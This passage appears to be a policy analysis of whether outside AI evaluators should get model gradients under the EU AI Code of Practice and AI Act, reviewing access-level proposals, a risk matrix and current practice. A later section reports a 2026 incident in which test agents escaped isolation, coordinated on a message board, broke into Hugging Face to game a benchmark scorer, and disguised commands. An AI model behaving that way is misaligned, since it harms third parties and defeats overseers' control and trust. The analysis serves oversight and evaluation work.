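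The hospital's checker gets much less from the Code. Appendix 3 covers tests for systemic risk, which signatories run in full before they put a model on the market and again after certain changes. It does not cover a customer's checks of individual answers. The Code lists hallucination and "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk, so an evaluator might ask for gradients to study when a model makes mistakes. But that study would use chosen test questions, and it would not entitle anyone to a gradient for every question a doctor asks.

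### What "as appropriate" requires

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Gradients are suitable for many tests, but it is harder to show that they are necessary. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, activations from one hidden layer were enough to detect familiar kinds of lie, so a provider could reasonably offer activations and refuse gradients to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is lying. An evaluator who wants to know which parts of an input drive a decision has a stronger case for gradients, because they helped with that task in the *Pando* experiments and activations did not.

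The most natural reading is that a signatory has to provide gradients when a test needs them and may refuse when something less revealing would do. Another definition seems to make every item on the list compulsory, because it tells signatories to treat a list introduced by "including" as the minimum. But here "as appropriate" comes straight after "including", and the list ends with "and/or".

Appendix 3.2 could help an evaluator argue that a test needs gradients. Under it, signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse the model could. If the model's weights are public, those people can compute gradients, so evaluators should have them too. Attackers of a closed model normally can't compute gradients unless they have stolen the weights. If a test assumes such a theft, the evaluator would have a stronger case for fine-tuning access than for gradients,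 since fine-tuning is what has brought back suppressed abilities in experiments.

Signatories may also consider the risk to the model's security when they decide how much access is adequate. They can't just cite the risk, because the same sentence commits them to put appropriate security measures in place. Appendix 4 gives examples of these measures for unreleased models, including secure enclaves and limits on the rate of output. A provider could therefore refuse to send out raw gradients and offer to run the evaluator's code in an enclave instead. Refusing both would be harder to defend if the test depended on gradients.

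The provider makes this decision first, but signatories agree to keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. A refusal that weakened an important test would arguably be one of those decisions, so a provider would be wise to write down its reasons.

### A voluntary code and a binding law

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Even adhering to the Code does not count as conclusive evidence of compliance.

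The European Commission has had its own enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act. The Commission can demand information, require access to a model, and order a recall. Article 92 of the Act lets it request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The article doesn't mention gradients, but its wording is broad enough that the Commission could ask for them.

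These powers belong to the Commission. A hospital can't use them to get gradients from a provider, and its checker can't either unless the Commission appoints that checker as an expert. For everyone else, access depends on what the provider will agree to in a contract.

### How much access the experts recommend

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to make the Code's wording more concrete. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to test it.

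| Level | Main forms of model access | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities and control over sampling | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

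Charnock and colleagues include gradients only in AL3, their top level of access. They put white-box access there because it had proved useful on open models but, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not piloted it on closed ones. They consider AL2 clearly within reach of today's companies. AL3 might suit a model that is much more capable than earlier ones, or one where privacy-preserving tools make deeper access safe.

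Their lowest level, AL1, may be too low for the Code. They treat it as the minimum, although they add that following best practice may not be enough to comply. One of the Code's recitals is stricter, because signatories recognise in it that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with something less advanced. On that reading, a provider of a powerful new model would usually start at AL2. The definition of best practice also depends on what providers accept, so sharing gradients can't become best practice if no provider ever does it, however useful the gradients are.

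Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of white-box access by offering it through an API, so that the weights never leave the provider's servers. This only partly solves the problem for gradients, because they do leave the servers, and a few thousand can be enough to reconstruct the output layer.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit should provide, with deeper access at the higher levels. They recommend the first level, which is the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second soon, which would involve more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. This limits how well gradients could expose a dishonest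 provider, because at the levels auditors can reach today, the provider would compute the gradients and the auditor would largely have to trust the results.

The same proposal suggests that a few members of the audit team could read sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system could summarise material the auditors may not see. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. The comparison works well for documents, which reveal only what is written in them, but less well for gradients, because someone who collects enough gradients may be able to work out weights that the company never meant to show.

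In May 2026, Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI published a shorter list. They recommend that evaluators receive at least the model's raw written reasoning, its internal activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and all relevant tools. Gradients are not on the list, which is consistent with the experiments on test recognition that Apollo Research cites, none of which needed gradients.

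Apollo Research also asks for parity between internal and external evaluators. If a company's own safety tests relied on some form of access, outsiders should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. A provider that used gradients in its own tests for deception would therefore have to offer outside evaluators the same, or a function that gives the same results, but a provider that never used gradients would not. Under parity, nobody has to decide in the abstract which data evaluators need, but the rule could discourage a company from using a method it would then have to share.

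Others would set the minimum lower. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued in 2024 that auditors should get at least black-box access, partly because it reveals less about trade secrets and private data. They left room for more access where an audit requires it. Cen later co-wrote the study by Goyal and colleagues, which suggests that an auditor who can't get a model's internals might negotiate for more data or computing power instead. Its results support this for fairness audits but not for catching a developer who swaps responses.

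Companies have mostly resisted broad access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, holds that outside assessors should complement a developer's internal testing, not replace it. According to Hurel and colleagues' summary of the Forum's position, assessors should confirm that the developer's own tests are sound, try independent methods on the same claims, and add capacity where the developer is short of it. A provider could accept this role for assessors and still refuse to release gradients, since an outsider can confirm many results by repeating the same queries.

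### The RUSI matrix

The Access–Risk Matrix, which Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026, is the most detailed attempt to rate the risks of access. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all, and had participants and other specialists review drafts. The group included people from AI companies, evaluation bodies, governments and cybersecurity. Hurel and colleagues state that their views aren't necessarily those of Google, which supported the project.

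A "high" rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A "medium" rating means the access helps the attack but isn't its main mechanism, and a "low" rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows the ratings for sending queries, reading a model's internals and changing them.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
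|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Reconstructing capabilities | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Manipulating the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Bypassing safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen credentials | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after it should end | Medium | Not rated | High |

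These ratings are defined by what an attack depends on, not by how likely it is or how much damage it would do. Bypassing safeguards is therefore rated a high risk for someone who can only send queries and a medium one for someone who can read the internals, even though an attacker with both would be better equipped. Most people who bypass safeguards do it by writing prompts, so queries are the main mechanism and access to the internals merely helps.

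The matrix doesn't rate gradients. Hurel and colleagues mention them in their definition of AL3, which they took from Charnock and colleagues, but the row for reading internals covers activations, weights and architecture. The rating for theft is high because a checker with access to the weights could copy them directly. A checker that receives only gradients can't do that, and the rating is probably too high for a few dozen gradients. For tens of thousands, it may be about right, at least for the output layer. The high rating for accidental exposure applies more readily to gradients, because a stored gradient can leak through a badly configured server just as a file of weights can.

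The matrix also does not distinguish a raw gradient from a score computed from one, although the two differ greatly in the risk of theft and exposure. The paper's recommendations are more useful here. They call for evaluators to request only what a test requires and for developers to make it technically difficult to extract anything more. A provider that followed this advice would keep the gradient and release the score. The recommended safeguards also include login credentials that expire automatically and a duty to report breaches, which would suit a hospital's checker as well as a safety evaluator.

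Hurel and colleagues conclude that third-party access calls for protections matched to each threat rather than a blanket restriction. The main limitation of their matrix is that it rates only the risks of access and not what evaluators would gain, so it can't show whether a form of access is worthwhile. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "indicative rather than conclusive" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

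### What outside evaluators receive

Current practice falls well short of most of these proposals. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports and found that outside evaluators were often limited to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Evaluators also had little time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

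Some evaluators have received more. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters worked, their known weaknesses and the scores they produced. OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Companies have also at times offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which an outside evaluator had received white-box access to a closed model.

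Little suggests that this changed for gradients later in 2026. In May, Apollo Research, which says it has worked with all the frontier labs on pre-release tests, was still asking for activations. The enclave pilot with Gemini in August was a black-box test. An OpenAI programme gives vetted cybersecurity researchers a more permissive model, though Hurel and colleagues note that it doesn't extend to other kinds of evaluation. The programme shows that a provider can offer some people more than it offers the public, based on who they are and what they need it for.

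Outsiders can't be sure this picture is complete. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies usually grant deeper access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An evaluator may already have used gradients under such a contract, but if so, neither side has published an account that others could learn from.

### The investigation at OpenAI

A serious incident in July 2026 shows what outsiders can get when a company has strong reasons to cooperate. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another began exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were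 looking for clues about how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke at length with nine researchers and analysed the material using free access to GPT-5.6 Sol worth roughly $400,000.

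The investigation also had considerable limits. The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be effective. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report except the scope and terms of the work. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. One passage they mark as redacted concerned how the main model was trained and used.

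They also could not query that model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not query it either. This ruled out gradients, because computing them requires running the model. To investigate an incident with gradients or any other white-box method, a provider has to keep a working copy of the model and the exact inputs.

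Better records mattered more in this case than deeper access would have. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators expanded and revised their report substantially after each return visit. Most of their questions were about what the agents did, what they wrote to one another and whether they tried to hide it. The investigators would have learned little about these things from a gradient for a single step.

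Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. They checked samples by hand and found some errors, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also disguised commands as different ones. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but they might have missed more careful disguises.

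Goyal and colleagues call METR and Redwood Research's investigation the only external one into the breach and cite it as evidence that auditors lack authority. "Only" needs some qualification, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions other outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, whom OpenAI engaged to validate its main findings. But those advisers worked for OpenAI, while METR and Redwood Research, which investigated with OpenAI's permission, published their own account. Goyal and colleagues also note that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's frontier AI law, which defines reportable incidents narrowly.

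### How far expert judgement can go

The proposals from early 2026 agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood helped write both the access levels and the auditing proposal. Yoshua Bengio, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung chaired or vice-chaired working groups for the Code and also co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper. At least five of that paper's co-authors took part in the RUSI project, which adopted the access levels. Some overlap is unavoidable in such a small field, but four documents with similar conclusions shouldn't count as four separate confirmations. The auditing proposal also carries a note that its authors, apart from Miles Brundage, do not necessarily endorse every claim in it.

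People who have evaluated models are a good source on what access they had and where a lack of access stopped them. Security specialists know how credentials get stolen and how files end up on open servers, and the RUSI matrix benefits from their experience. Together, these experts can make a sensible list of ways an arrangement might fail and agree on terms, so that "grey-box" means the same thing in two contracts.

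Experts are less able to judge how large the risks and benefits of gradients are, because hardly anyone has relevant experience. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could allow an evaluator to recover parameters. One of the studies they cite for this is by Milli and colleagues, whose theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer. The warning is reasonable, and the mathematics of the output layer supports it. But experiments are needed to establish how much of a frontier model an attacker would recover from 10,000 gradients, or how many more wrong answers a hospital would catch by using gradients.

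Ratings such as "high" and "medium" also hide differences that matter to a decision. A provider might accept a one-in-100,000 chance per year that a checker's gradients lead to the theft of a layer, but refuse a one-in-100 chance. Experts could instead give numerical estimates, which others could later compare with what happened. Similarly, Hurel and colleagues want evaluators and companies to collect data on threats and on how well safeguards work as more evaluations take place, and to use it to revise the matrix. To collect such data on gradients, a provider would have to start releasing them to somebody, perhaps from an older model whose weights it could risk losing.
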